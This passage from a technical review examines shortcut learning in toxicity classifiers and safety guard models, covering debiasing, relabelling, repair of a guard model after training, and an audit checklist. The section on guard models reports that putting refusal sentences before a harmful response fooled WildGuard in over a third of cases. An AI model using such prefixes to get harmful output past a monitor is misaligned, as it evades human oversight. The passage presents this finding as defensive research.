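The table shows F1 on the original test labels and the false positive rate for three kinds of tweet. The last column shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often each model flagged tweets by African American authors and tweets by white authors in a separate collection without toxicity labels.

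| Training | F1 | Identity terms | Swear words | African American English | Gap by author's race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.923 | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Debiased, word list | 0.869 | 11.2% | 44.6% | – | – |
| Debiased, dialect | 0.923 | – | – | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 0.922 | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| Hard third | 0.926 | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Easy third | 0.919 | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% | 7.8 |
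| Relabelled | 0.916 | – | – | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Debiased training with the word list cut false positives on swear words by 20 points, but F1 fell by more than five points. This method didn't help with harmless identity terms. Training on the hard third of the data preserved F1 and reduced false positives on identity terms and dialect, but the gap between authors hardly changed. AFLite made almost no difference to false positives.

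The easy third shows why an audit needs to test the model as well as the data. Swear words were more strongly correlated with toxicity in that subset than in the full dataset (0.77 versus 0.67), yet the model trained on the subset had a lower false positive rate on tweets with swear words than the ordinary model. Changing the strength of a correlation in the data doesn't reliably change the model's reliance on it in the same direction.

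A fourth group, tweets containing slurs and similar terms, is too small to judge. The published false positive rates are consistent with a group of only 14 harmless tweets, so a single tweet would change the rate by about seven percentage points.

Relabelling had the lowest false positive rate on dialect and the smallest gap between authors, although it changed only about 1% of all labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than trying to train a fair model on biased ones. The evidence supports this for dialect, but the comparison favours relabelling because a model trained with fewer toxic labels on dialect tweets will flag fewer of them. They don't report how much real abuse in the dialect the model missed as a result.

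The new labels were also imperfect. Three of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 84% on average. Some translations had removed a swear word along with the dialect, which makes the text more likely to be labelled harmless. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, and recommend human translations and annotators who speak the dialect.

They also tested the word-based and filtering methods on Dinan's sentences, in which the toxic examples contain hardly any swear words. Debiased training improved the results and filtering did not, but every model did poorly. The models evidently learned to rely less on swear words without learning to recognise polite insults.

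### Repairing guard models after training

Developers who use somebody else's guard model usually can't change its training data. The word-shuffling correction for WildGuard gained some precision but lost recall, while the repair by Feng and colleagues worked better. For 37.7% of the harmful responses in WildGuard's test set, adding at least one of three refusal sentences at the start changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Neutral sentences did so for only 0.7%.

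The repair switches off some of the guard's internal components. It selects them using 300 examples in which refusal language had misled the guard and 150 ordinary refusals and compliant responses whose verdicts should stay the same. In WildGuard, it switched off 8.6% of the eligible components, after which refusal sentences misled the guard on 2.9% of the harmful responses. The repair also worked when the refusal sentence came in the middle or at the end of a response, although in the examples it came only at the start.

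After the repair, WildGuard also caught 72.0% of the unaltered harmful responses, up from 67.4%. But the share of real refusals it recognised fell from 98.0% to 93.1%, so the components had evidently helped it recognise refusals. The smallest Qwen guard's detection rate for harmful responses fell by three percentage points.

A different approach leaves the model unchanged and edits each incoming text. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a second language model write versions of the text with the shortcut changed, then take a weighted average of the first model's predictions. Their best variant performed almost as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data. The right weights depend on the training data, which a user normally can't see, so the method needs assumptions about that data. A moderation service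 would also have to pay for several extra model calls per message.

Neither method finds the shortcut in the first place. UNMASK's search could help, since it also works on comparisons between chatbot answers. In the safety part of RewardBench2, a test set for reward models, the search found that apologetic refusals predicted the human preference perfectly. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on this pattern, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results for judges make it plausible that some do.

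### What a classifier loses with a clue

Most of these repairs cost something because the clue also supported correct decisions. Bansal and Sharma measured this with comments containing "kill", using a selection of Civil Comments that exaggerates the word's link to toxicity. Each figure is the share of comments that BERT classified correctly:

| Training | Harmless, with "kill" | Toxic, with "kill" | All comments |
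|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 96.7% | 79.4% |
| Word removed from the texts | 15.2% | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| Equal numbers from each group | 28.3% | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| Extra weight on the worst group | 44.9% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| Effect set to the estimate | 10.1% | 95.7% | 79.7% |

Compared with ordinary training, giving extra weight to the worst-performing group would wrongly flag 391 fewer of every 1,000 harmless comments containing "kill", but miss 248 more of every 1,000 toxic ones. Removing the word doesn't help much, because harmless comments with "kill" tend to contain other violent words.

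The last row shows Bansal and Sharma's own method, which is meant to give the word as much influence as they estimate it should have. It has the highest overall accuracy but still flags nine in ten harmless comments containing "kill", so it is a poor remedy for the people who write them.

UNMASK's results on Civil Comments are more encouraging. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's final layer, using data in which each pattern was equally common in toxic and harmless comments. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups. The lowest of these 16 figures rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, or about 160 more errors per 10,000 comments.

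With a training method similar to Zhou and colleagues' debiased training, UNMASK's patterns did worse than single words chosen by PMI. The resulting model wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight groups, but it also missed more toxic ones, which left members of these groups more exposed to abuse. The false positive rate alone would have shown only the improvement.

How much a correction reduces a classifier's performance depends on how much real evidence the clue contains. Feng and colleagues could remove most of WildGuard's reliance on refusal language with little loss of performance, because an added refusal is not evidence of whether the rest of a response is harmful. Group names and violent words are harder to separate from abuse. Garg and colleagues also report that replacing specific words with more general ones can cause a "bias shift", in which the classifier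 becomes biased against the replacements.

### An audit for toxicity and personal data

The same sequence works for both kinds of classifier, although the edits differ:

1. Write down what counts as toxic or personal, then label a random sample of real texts without looking at the classifier's output. For personal data, this means reading whole texts, not only the marked spans.
2. Record where each training text and label came from, and remove duplicates. Test which words, sources, lengths and formats predict the label. For personal data, include the position of a value, the words next to it and the program that generated it.
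3. Have people who know the subject sort the suspicious patterns into irrelevant ones, real evidence, and those that are relevant but not sufficient. Speakers of a dialect should judge its words, and clinicians the numbers in medical notes.
4. Change one thing at a time and see whether the verdict changes. For toxicity, swap the group, reword the text in another dialect, or quote the insult in order to condemn it. For personal data, swap the name, move the explanatory phrase, or turn an account number into a quantity. Leaving out one source at a time shows how the classifier copes with unfamiliar text.
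5. Choose the remedy that fits the fault. Correct the labels if they are wrong, collect or write the missing combinations if the texts are unbalanced, and adjust the training or the finished model if the data can't be changed.
6. Repeat the tests on texts that played no part in the repair, preferably by different writers. Report wrongful flags and missed cases separately for each group or type of personal data, along with the number of examples behind each figure.
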